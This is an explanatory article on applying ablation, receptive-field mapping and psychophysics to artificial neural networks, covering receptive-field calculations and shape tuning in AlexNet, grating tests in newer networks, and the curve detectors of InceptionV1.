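# Ablation, receptive fields and psychophysics as methods for studying artificial neural networks

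## What it means to experiment on a trained network

Neuroscientists and psychologists developed ablation, receptive-field mapping and psychophysics to study brains and perception, and researchers now also use these methods on artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network is a computer program that performs a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text, by passing numbers through many simple connected elements. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of connection strengths from examples, and the engineers who run it usually cannot say how the trained network arrives at its answers. Researchers therefore experiment on the network. They switch parts off to see what fails (ablation), chart what individual parts respond to (receptive-field mapping), and measure how the network's answers change as they vary a stimulus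 in small steps (psychophysics).

### The parts of a network

A unit is one element of a network whose activity a researcher can read off as a number. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a review for vision scientists, prefers the word to "neuron" because it keeps the model apart from the biology. The standard unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

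$$y = f\left(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

The result y is the unit's activation for that input. A weight is the strength of one connection, and it can be negative. A common choice for f outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With b = −1 and weights of 2 and −3, inputs of 1 and 0 give an activation of 1, while inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of −2, so the activation is 0. The nonlinear step matters because any stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

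Units are arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, each layer passes its activations only to later layers, from the input (pixel values, for instance) to an output layer that might have one unit per object category. Training starts from random weights. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how a slight change to each weight would change the network's error on some examples, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After many rounds, the engineers stop training and freeze the weights, so the same image always produces the same activations.

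A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. Each unit in an early layer takes input from a small patch of the picture, and the network repeats the same weights at every position, so a detector for a slanted edge works anywhere in the image. Units that share the same weights form a channel. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can change its activation. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer until those of the last units cover the whole picture. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned computer vision towards neural networks, has five convolutional layers and three in which every unit takes input from the entire layer before. It has about 60 million weights and learned 1,000 object categories from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its first layer has about 290,000 units, but Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018),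 in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, count only 96 distinct ones, repeated over a grid of 55 by 55 positions.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it. An attention head computes, for each token, how much weight to give the tokens before it, and brings in a correspondingly weighted mix of information from them. A feed-forward layer then works on each token separately, with two rounds of weighted sums and a nonlinear function between them; its intermediate elements are what researchers usually mean by a language model's neurons. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer changes the vector x at a token in two steps:

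$$x' = x + \sum_h a_h, \qquad x'' = x' + m(x')$$

Here a_h is the output of head h at that token and m is the feed-forward layer. Removing a head deletes one term from the sum, which changes the input to every later part of the network. Finally, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

### The three methods

In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years had said almost nothing but the syllable "tan", though he seemed to follow what people told him. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that speech depended on that region. A lesion study like this tests whether a task needs the damaged part. A single patient is weak evidence, because speaking may be harder than understanding and so suffer first from any damage. Carl Wernicke's patients of the 1870s, who had damage further back in the left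 hemisphere, spoke fluently but understood poorly. Difficulty alone cannot explain both this pattern and Broca's. Neurologists came to call such a pair a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but not B and another impairs B but not A.

To perform an ablation, also called a lesion, on a trained network, the experimenter overwrites the activation of a chosen unit, channel or head and runs the test again. The simplest replacement value is zero. But if a unit's activation is normally around 5, setting it to 0 can give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training, so researchers often use the unit's average activation instead. With either replacement, failure on the task shows that the network depended on the ablated part, but that part may only have supplied something another part needed to carry out the lost ability.

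Receptive-field mapping identifies the inputs that a part responds to. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while they projected spots and bars of light onto a screen. In 1959 they reported neurons that fired only for light in one small region of the visual field, and many of these responded most strongly to a bar or edge at one angle. A plot of a neuron's firing against the angle is called a tuning curve, and the same plot can be made for a unit's activation. Selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of inputs than to others.

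*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review that compares the tools of the two fields, notes that neuroscientists also use "receptive field" loosely for the stimulus that drives a neuron most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts from the search for such stimuli in neuroscience and surveys the equivalent methods for artificial networks. A program begins with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation. Kriegeskorte gives two reasons to be careful with visualizations of units in general. First, a unit deep in a network does not compare the image with a fixed template, so no single picture describes it. Second, researchers tend to show units with a meaning people can recognise, although neighbouring units may have no such meaning.

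Barrett and colleagues distinguish what a unit responds to from how much the network depends on it. Only an ablation can show whether the network depends on a unit, because a unit with a sharp tuning curve can still be dispensable.

Psychophysics measures how a system responds to stimuli without altering its internal parts. Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, founded it with an 1860 book in which he tried to relate sensations to physical quantities by measurement. He built on Ernst Weber's finding that the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the magnitude being judged. Someone who can just tell 103 grams from 100, for example, needs about 206 grams to notice a difference from 200. In a typical hearing experiment, the experimenter plays a faint tone many times at each of several loudness levels and records how often the listener reports hearing it. The psychometric function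 is the curve relating stimulus strength to the proportion of trials on which the stimulus is reported, and the threshold is the strength at which the curve reaches a chosen level, often 50%. To apply the method to a network, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, holds everything else constant, and measures how the network as a whole behaves.

### What researchers call it

This work has no settled name. Kriegeskorte's 2015 review defines "synthetic neurophysiology" as the computational analysis of artificial networks' responses and dynamics, aimed at a higher-level understanding of their mechanisms. He applies the term to earlier visualization studies and does not claim to have invented it. In 2018, Pospisil and colleagues introduced "artiphysiology" to describe treating network units as an electrophysiologist treats neurons; they showed AlexNet the same 362 shapes that an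 earlier study had shown to monkeys. An undated introduction to feature visualization by the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems uses the phrase "in silico neurophysiologists". "AI neuroscience" and "artificial neuroscience" are also used, more loosely, and their origin is unclear.

These names mostly bring to mind recording from single cells. Much of the work is now part of a broader field called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the interactions of its internal parts. Psychophysical studies of networks are often given neither label, because they do not require access to those parts.

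### How a network differs from a brain as a subject

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), that artificial networks are easier to study than brains, though he says he knows little neuroscience. A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of images, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue, and return later to exactly the same units. The researcher can also read the weights directly, whereas a complete wiring diagram of a brain would still not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Because many artificial neurons share weights, there are also fewer distinct ones to study. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early vision of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, at about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough to study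 one at a time.

A researcher can just as easily silence a unit, force it to a chosen value or rewrite its weights, and then reload the original file. Different researchers can also study the same network. Olah and his colleagues all know that the unit they label 4c:447 in InceptionV1 is a car detector, while a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. Barrett and colleagues add that the experimenter can know every stimulus a network has received and can compute how any small change to a weight would alter the output.

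This list assumes that the weights are public. For many commercial language models they are not, which leaves outside researchers with little beyond psychophysics. Researchers who share a network are also studying only one specimen. Barrett and colleagues cite a comparison of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. As groups, the units overlapped in what they represented, but individual units differed, so unit 447 in another training run may have nothing to do with cars. Broca's successors could look for the same fold of cortex in the next patient because evolution and development give human brains a shared anatomy, whereas separately trained networks share only the design their engineers gave them.

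Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, explain why this absence of biology matters for single-unit work. In a linear network, rotating a layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves the output exactly the same, although every unit now has a different tuning curve. Brains have less of this freedom because neurons cannot fire at negative rates and each spike uses energy. When two such neurons have to carry two independent, suitably distributed variables, the arrangement that uses the least energy gives each neuron one variable, and its tuning is then meaningful. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that the brain may be a more interpretable network than people often think, which counts against Olah's picture of an easy subject and a hard one. The rectified units of an image classifier also cannot take negative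 values, so single-unit tuning is more likely to be meaningful there than in a transformer's residual stream, where values of either sign are normal.

Wiring length also constrains how brains are organized. Long connections take up space and use energy, so neurons with similar tuning tend to lie close together, and a stroke that destroys a patch of cortex often destroys related functions. In an ordinary artificial network, the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so adjacent units need not have related functions. The experimenter has to decide which units belong together before removing them, and that decision can affect the result.

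A trained network's responses also usually lack noise. When Pospisil and colleagues compared AlexNet with neurons from V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system, they had to correct the neural data for variation from trial to trial, but the network's responses had none. This makes recording easier, but it removes something psychophysics relies on. A human psychometric function slopes gently partly because a person hears the same faint tone on one trial and misses it on the next, whereas a frozen classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. To get a proportion, the experimenter must vary the images, add noise, or (with a language model) sample answers at random from the probabilities the model computes. The threshold then depends partly on that choice.

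Full access to a network does not by itself explain how it works. Barrett and colleagues observed that researchers could measure everything in these networks but still lacked a good theory of them. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, cites results showing that the number of ablations needed for a complete account of a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of units. Testing every combination of AlexNet's 96 first-layer channels would take 2⁹⁶ experiments, about 8 × 10²⁸. Researchers who ablate units one by one, or in a few chosen groups, test a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and hope that the rest would not change their conclusions.

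### Two aims

Researchers run these experiments either to understand the network itself or to use it as a model of the brain, and papers often mix the two aims. On the first, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) that understanding such "computational brains" is interesting as basic science and also helps engineers to improve them. The second aim rests on findings such as one that Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, described to The Transmitter. She said that networks trained only to recognise images responded much as monkey brains do, although nothing in their training required it.

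The aims require different evidence. If ablating a unit makes AlexNet fail at recognising dogs, that is a fact about AlexNet whether or not any animal has a similar cell. The claim that the unit models a cell also requires recordings from animals, and it can be false even if the first claim is true. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, attributes much of the dispute over networks as brain models to unstated disagreement about what would count as progress. Pospisil and colleagues hoped that single units in networks would become a guide to sensory cortex, but their measurements of AlexNet's units are also useful to people who only want to understand the network. From here on, the subject is the network itself.

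Researchers can also use networks to test the methods themselves. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their standard analyses find what they are looking for, and that networks are suitable for gathering such evidence. Other researchers had already tried the same kind of check on a microprocessor, which its designers understand completely.

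## Mapping receptive fields and shape tuning in AlexNet

In a convolutional network, the design of the layers sets the outer limit of each unit's receptive field, so researchers can calculate that limit before showing the network an image. A neurophysiologist has to find a neuron's receptive field by moving a stimulus around until the neuron fires.

### The field that the architecture fixes

The calculation needs two numbers for each layer. The kernel width k is the number of neighbouring positions in the previous layer, along one side, from which a unit takes input. The stride s is the step between one unit and the next. AlexNet's first convolutional layer, conv1, has a kernel width of 11 and a stride of 4, so each unit takes in an 11 by 11 patch of pixels and adjacent units' patches are four pixels apart. In later layers, every additional position that a unit covers widens its field by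 the distance in pixels between adjacent inputs, which is the product of all the earlier strides. Starting from r(0) = 1, the width of the field at layer l is

$$r(l) = r(l-1) + \big(k(l)-1\big)\prod_{i<l} s(i)$$

Pooling layers count as well. In AlexNet each pooling unit passes on the largest value in a 3 by 3 block.

| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Field width (pixels) |
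|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |

At conv2, for instance, adjacent inputs are 8 pixels apart, so a kernel of width 5 adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels to the previous 19. The input image is 227 pixels wide, so a conv5 unit can draw on about half the image's area. Units in the three fully connected layers that follow can draw on the whole image.

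This is the theoretical receptive field. Pixels outside it cannot affect the unit, but those inside it differ greatly in their influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) measured a pixel's influence as the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel, averaged over many inputs. They called the region where this influence is not negligible the effective receptive field.

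Central pixels have more influence because more routes lead from them to the unit. Take a one-dimensional network of three layers with kernels of width 3. Seven input pixels can affect a unit at the top, and the numbers of routes from them are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and each corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, influence is proportional to the number of routes. As the number of layers n grows, its profile approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of

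$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical width, n(k − 1) + 1, grows linearly with n, while σ grows only with √n. With kernels of width 3, the band within two standard deviations of the centre covers 66% of the theoretical width after 5 layers, 36% after 20 and 18% after 80.

Trained networks do not have equal weights, but Luo and colleagues extended the argument to random weights and, under further assumptions, to rectified units. Their simulations came close to the predicted square-root growth. *Capacity allocation through neural network layers*, a 2019 paper, derives the same Gaussian by treating influence as diffusing down through the layers. Luo and colleagues also found that training widened the effective field in a network that labelled every part of a street scene. The top convolutional units had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, and their effective diameter was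 about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterwards, which is still about 7% of the theoretical area. Strides above 1 widen the effective field quickly, so AlexNet, with five convolutional layers and three such strides before conv5, should use a larger share of its theoretical field than a very deep stack.

### Finding a field with stimuli

Researchers have to measure a real neuron's effective receptive field experimentally, and the result depends partly on the stimulus. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traces the term "receptive field" to Charles Sherrington, who introduced it in 1906 when describing the scratch reflex of the skin. In the 1930s Haldan Hartline applied it to vision by shining light on a frog's retina while recording from single fibres of the optic nerve. He had trouble locating the edge of a field because it moved with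 the brightness of the light and how far the retina had adapted to it.

Experimenters still usually start with spots and bars. In reverse correlation, they instead show a long series of random patterns and average the ones that preceded a spike. For a network, they weight each pattern by the unit's activation before averaging. The average maps a unit well if the unit simply adds up its inputs, but it can be blank if the unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative, because the two cancel.

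In a network, researchers can also map a receptive field with occlusion or gradients. For occlusion, they cover one small part of an image at a time and record how much the unit's activation changes, which takes one run of the network for each position. A gradient map takes a single backward pass and gives the influence of every pixel, but only for very small changes to the pixels.

Gradients and occlusion give a reasonable reference map of a unit's receptive field, so a network can also be used to test the spots and bars that physiologists rely on. Fu ran this test on AlexNet and two later image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. For each layer, Fu presented 33,984 black or white bars of different lengths, widths, angles and positions. Fu then mapped each unit with a response-weighted sum of the bars that drove it to at least half its maximum response to any bar. The reference was a gradient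 map averaged over the 100 natural image patches that excited the unit most. Gradient maps can mislead, so Fu also covered parts of the same patches with squares of random noise, and this occlusion method gave almost the same maps as the gradients.

Bars located excitatory receptive fields well in conv2 of AlexNet. Among units whose maps had a clear centre, the horizontal centre on the bar map correlated at 0.81 with the centre on the reference map. The correlation dropped sharply from conv3 on, partly because most reference fields in these layers sit near the middle of the theoretical field, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the bar-map centres also scattered widely around the reference centres, and the two kinds of map overlapped less. VGG16 showed a similar decline. In ResNet18, the results rose and fell irregularly from layer to layer. Fu could not explain this but suspected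 that skip connections were involved.

The likely reason is that bars are poor stimuli for deep units. Every AlexNet unit responded more strongly to its best natural patch than to any bar, and the best black or white bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best patches. Colour accounts for some of the failures. Unit 50 in conv3 responds to magenta near the centre of its field, but mapping with black and white bars placed its excitatory region too far to the right. Mapping with coloured bars placed it in the centre. But coloured bars did not reverse the overall decline, and a unit's sensitivity to colour did not predict how well black and white bars mapped it. Fu concluded that many deep units need a combination of texture, colour and shape.

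### Shape tuning with stimuli from monkey experiments

After locating a unit's receptive field, an experimenter can vary a property of the stimulus inside it and plot a tuning curve. This is hardly necessary for AlexNet's first layer. Each conv1 unit multiplies its patch of pixels by a fixed 11 by 11 filter, so the filter is a picture of the pattern the unit prefers. Many of the 96 filters are striped patches with a definite angle and stripe width. In later layers the weights apply to the activations of other units, so a researcher learns much less from looking at the weights directly.

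For the later layers, Pospisil and colleagues used the 362 stimuli from a 2001 study in which Pasupathy and Connor recorded from 109 V4 neurons in macaques. The stimuli were 51 simple closed shapes, each shown at up to eight rotations. Many of the neurons responded to a particular curve at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp point at the top left. For AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues drew the shapes in white on black, the largest 32 pixels across. They did not have to search for the centre of each receptive field because the network's layout gives its exact position. They tested only the central copy of each convolutional unit, plus every fully connected unit, for a total of 22,096 units. They left conv1 out of the comparison with V4 because its receptive fields are too small to hold the shapes.

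AlexNet was trained on photographs, so it was not obvious that it would respond to white shapes on black. In the convolutional layers, the shapes produced about as wide a range of activations as photographs did. In the fully connected layers, the range was between a third and a half as wide. Across the network, 13% of units did not respond to any shape and 7% responded to exactly one. The researchers excluded units whose responses were more sparse or less sparse than any they had seen in V4.

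To describe the tuning, they used the angular position and curvature (APC) model from the monkey study. The model reduces a shape to a list of points along its outline. Each point has a curvature c, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp bulge, and an angle a, its direction from the centre of the shape. The predicted response to shape i is

$$R_i = k\,\max_j\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

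Each exponential is a bell-shaped tuning curve. The first peaks at the preferred curvature μ_c and the second at the preferred angle μ_a. The values of σ set how quickly the response falls from the peak, and k is a scale factor. The model takes the maximum over all points j, so only the best-matching part of the outline determines the predicted response. For example, unit 113 in conv2 appeared to prefer a sharp point at 135°, the upper left, with a σ_a of 23°. Moving the point by 45° cuts the predicted response to about 15% of its peak, unless another part of the shape fits better.

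For each unit, the researchers tried 65,536 combinations of the four tuning parameters and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the measured activations. To check whether searching so many combinations could produce good fits by chance, they also shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. The correlation was below 0.07 for 99% of units after shuffling, but above 0.07 for 99% of units with the real data. The typical fit improved only slightly with depth. From conv2 onward, the median correlation in each layer was somewhat higher than the 0.48 for V4 neurons, but correcting the neurons for noise raised their median above that of every layer.

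### Keeping the same preference across positions

A V4 neuron that responds most strongly to shapes with a point at the upper left usually still does so when the shape moves to another part of its receptive field. A unit in a convolutional network may not, even though the network repeats each detector across the image. When a shape moves, different copies of the unit respond to it. Any single copy now receives the shape in a different part of its own receptive field, where the inputs have different weights, so its ranking of the shapes can change completely.

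Pospisil and colleagues shifted the shapes sideways in steps of two pixels and recorded a unit's responses to all of them at each position. Writing p_i for the list of responses at position i, they calculated translation invariance as

$$TI = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}$$

The score is 1 if moving the shapes only multiplies all the responses by the same factor, and 0 if the responses at different positions are unrelated. Positions where the unit barely responds have little effect on the score, unlike in an ordinary average of correlations.

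Unit 113 in conv2 failed this test despite its good fit to the APC model. When the shapes were about 13 pixels left of centre, it still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but the pattern of responses was almost uncorrelated with the pattern at the centre. Translation invariance rose steeply with depth. Only conv5 and the three fully connected layers had median scores close to or above the median for 39 V4 neurons from a second monkey study.

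The researchers report distributions and examples, not a count of the units that match V4. They defined a benchmark for an excellent V4 neuron by combining the best curvature fit from one set of recordings (0.80) with the best invariance from the other (0.97). No actual neuron had both. Unit 3591 in the second fully connected layer, FC7, came closest, with a curvature fit of 0.77 and an invariance of 0.91. In a random sample of 100 FC7 units, a few came near the benchmark and many outscored the average V4 neuron, whereas most units in a sample of 100 from conv2 were far from the benchmark. Substantial numbers of units close to the best V4 examples therefore appear only in the middle and deep layers.

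As a control for the effects of architecture, Pospisil and colleagues gave the same tests to an untrained AlexNet with random initial weights. Only about 14% of its units fitted the APC model with a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper end of the trained network's range. The difference in position invariance was larger, and fully connected units in the untrained network very rarely exceeded the trained median for their layer. Repeated filters and pooling, which engineers often credit with making networks invariant to position, were not enough to produce that invariance in single units. Finding out what in the training was responsible would require training the same architecture on other images or for another task.

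### How natural images changed the interpretation

A correlation of 0.77 means that the APC model accounts for about 59% of the variation in a unit's responses to the 362 shapes. This figure applies only to those shapes, which lack the texture, colour and clutter of photographs. Pospisil and colleagues therefore took the ten most V4-like units in each layer from conv2 up and searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that excited and suppressed them most. They then highlighted the pixels responsible by tracing each response back through the connections that contributed most to it.

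In conv2, the curvature description was misleading. Unit 113 responded best to lines at one angle, whatever their source. It had responded more strongly to shapes with a point at the upper left because those shapes have long edges at that angle. Other V4-like units in the layer responded as readily to the texture of a bedspread or a rocking-chair cushion as to the edge of an object.

Units in conv3 to conv5 responded more often to object boundaries. One in conv3 responded most strongly to the lower edge of pale objects, especially dogs' paws, and one in conv5 to upward points such as wolves' ears and church steeples. Pospisil and colleagues regard units in these layers as good working models of curvature tuning. They also suspect that they missed units that respond most strongly to dark shapes, because they never showed the network black shapes on white.

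The shapes captured less of what drove the units in the fully connected layers. The best photograph excited the chosen units about twice as much as the best shape in conv2 to conv4, four to five times as much in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times as much in the last. The last layer has one unit per category, and the ten units there that most resembled V4 neurons included those for red wolf and kit fox, whose ears form a dent between two points, and those for ping-pong ball and bathing cap, which have rounded tops. Outline probably contributes to these units' responses along with texture and colour, so curvature doesn't account for most of what the red wolf unit responds to.

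Similar scores on the same shapes thus came from units that respond to line angle in one layer, object edges in another and whole categories at the end of the network. A tuning model summarises a unit's responses to the stimuli used in the experiment. An account of the unit's role in recognising objects must also predict its responses to other images, and the photographs broadly supported the curvature account only for the middle layers. A researcher has to look at the weights to find out how a unit produces its tuning.

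### Gratings and receptive fields in newer networks

Researchers have since taken the same kind of measurement to other architectures. Much of the recent work uses gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. An experimenter can change a grating's angle, the width of its stripes, its contrast or its phase (the position of the stripes) while holding the other properties constant. A common summary of the resulting orientation tuning curve is the global orientation selectivity index:

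$$gOSI = \frac{\left|\sum_\theta R(\theta)\,e^{2i\theta}\right|}{\sum_\theta R(\theta)}$$

R(θ) is the response at angle θ. The factor of 2 is needed because a grating looks the same after half a turn. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally at all angles and 1 for a unit that responds at only one angle. For a smooth, cosine-shaped curve, an index of 0.3 means that the unit responds about four times as strongly at its best angle as at the perpendicular angle.

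Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, used this index on eight networks trained to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex from video. Although the networks were never trained on gratings, most had moderate orientation selectivity, averaging about 0.3, and preferred broad stripes, as mouse neurons do. Networks that predicted the neurons about equally well could still differ in how well their internal activations distinguished orientations. For two networks with prediction scores of 0.527 and 0.533, simple classifiers used these activations to identify which of eight orientations a grating had. They were correct 78% of the time for the first network and 61% for the second (chance is 12.5%). A good match to a brain's responses therefore does not guarantee a particular set of tuned units.

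Other recent studies test vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (2025) reports selectivity for orientation and colour. The test set in *IRIS* (2026) contains 720 full-contrast stripe patterns, which combine 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths. It leaves out very fine stripes because a network that samples an image patch by patch can respond to them as if they were broader.

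The theoretical receptive field gives almost no information about a vision transformer. The first step turns each image patch into a vector separately, so a unit's field at that point is one patch. In the usual design, attention then lets every patch receive information from every other, so the theoretical field of every unit from the first attention layer onward is the whole image. Theoretical fields were already large in deep convolutional networks. Fu found that those in the last layers of ResNet18 are larger than the input image.

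A transformer unit still has an effective receptive field, which researchers can measure with gradients or occlusion, but it is less stable than in AlexNet. A rectified unit in AlexNet also passes on different signals for different images, but these always come from within a fixed window. In a transformer, the attention weights depend on the image, so a unit may draw on one corner of one photograph and the opposite corner of the next. A map averaged over thousands of photographs could therefore show a broad blur that doesn't match the unit's field in any of them.

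Vision transformers also lack two conveniences of AlexNet. Pospisil and colleagues could test one central copy of each convolutional unit and take it to represent the rest. A vision transformer adds information about position to each patch, so the same unit can respond differently at different places and must be tested at more than one. Many of its internal values can also be negative, so the denominator of the selectivity index can approach zero, which makes the index meaningless. The researcher then has to choose how to treat negative responses before comparing such a unit with a neuron.

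*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) studies a transformer called POYO+, whose input is the recorded activity of neurons in mice watching gratings drift in eight directions at five temporal frequencies. A unit in this network can be tuned to the direction of a grating. But because the network receives no images, the unit's receptive field, meaning the region of the input that can change its activation, is a set of recorded neurons and moments in time.

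## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: checking tuning against wiring

Pospisil and colleagues measured which curves AlexNet's units respond to, but tuning alone doesn't show how the weights produce those responses. A team at OpenAI studied both questions for ten units in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured the units' responses, and its sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), explained how the weights produce them.

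The ten units are in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether units in a network track image properties that a person could name. Most accepted that first-layer units detect edges, but many doubted reports of units for ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw, and the layer is shallow enough for a researcher to follow every connection back to the pixels.

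Cammarata and colleagues made four claims about the units. The units respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany curves. They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. They have no important second function, and together they cover every orientation.

### Synthesising a preferred image

Feature visualization, which turns random noise into an image that strongly excites a unit, relies on backpropagation, as training does. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change to each pixel, rather than each weight, would change the unit's activation a, and moves every pixel of the image x in the direction that raises a:

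$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}(x_t)$$

Here η is the step size, and the method is called gradient ascent. For a first-layer unit, the gradient is the unit's own filter, so the image turns into a picture of that filter. For a deeper unit, the gradient changes as the image changes, and different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

Images optimized to activate the curve units always showed curves, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety among the images. This is good evidence that the units don't respond as strongly to anything else. The images also contained short lines perpendicular to the curve, which the team called combing and could not explain.

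Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that feature visualization separates causes from correlations, since everything in the picture was added to raise the unit's activation. A unit that responds only to dogs' ears should yield an ear, even if every photograph that excites it shows a whole dog. He cautions that the picture partly reflects regularization, the restrictions that programmers place on the search. Without these restrictions, gradient ascent often produces fine, noise-like patterns that mean nothing to a person. The picture also shows only the top of the unit's activation range, which ordinary photographs may rarely reach.

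### Photographs from the whole range of activations

Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled photographs at every level of activation for one unit, 3b:379. The unit's weighted sum averages about −200, and it outputs zero for any negative sum, so it is active in only 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from clear curves like the one in the synthesised picture. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise flawed. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation.

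Many of the photographs that activated unit 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, the researchers multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer, 3a, by its weight to 3b:379. They then synthesised a picture from these products, and it showed the curves in the photograph.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. Curves dominated at high activations, but high activations are so rare that most images he would call curves fall where the unit fires weakly or not at all. The team considered a count of images a poor measure of the unit's role, and instead calculated how much each label c contributes to the unit's average output:

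$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,P(c\mid a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}$$

Here p(a) is the proportion of images that give activation a, and P(c | a) is the proportion of those images with label c. An activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output.

The other 45% is open to dispute. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and noisy images. Their synthesised pictures show faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. But he knew the hypothesis when he labelled the images, and pictures built from the features that line and curve units in 3a respond to may tend to show lines and curves.

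### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The team drew its own curves because photographs are not labelled with the radius and orientation of the curves in them. The best drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Tight curves excited a unit over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, as expected, because a tight arc contains more directions. But some barely visible changes to a drawing changed the activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers describe the units as fragile.

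The units also respond weakly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the team drew pairs of straight lines meeting at a corner. A corner excited a unit when either arm lay along its preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms fitted the curve as closely as they could. Activation rose each time the team made the corner rounder.

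To test whether the ten units form a family, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one unit. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. Each tuning curve was roughly bell-shaped, but together the curves left two large gaps on one side of the circle of orientations and smaller gaps on the other. The "double curve" units in 3b, which respond to curves at two different orientations, partly explain these gaps.

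A tuning curve can still suggest the wrong description of a unit. Photographs showed that unit 4a:406, in the next layer, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Its tuning curve alone makes it look like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles.

### Reading the weights

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the curve detectors in layer 3b are built, mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in 3a. A 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, links each pair of units. When the simpler detector has the same orientation as the 3b unit, the positive weights form an arc, and a short piece of curve at any point on the arc excites the 3b unit if it runs in the right direction there. When the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

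A researcher could predict from these weights alone that a matching curve will excite the unit, a curve facing the other way will suppress it, and a corner with one arm along the arc will excite it weakly. The unit's responses to photographs and drawings match all three predictions. Most studies of single units don't compare wiring with responses in this way. The team already knew the units' tuning, so the test was not blind, but the weights could still have implied a different tuning.

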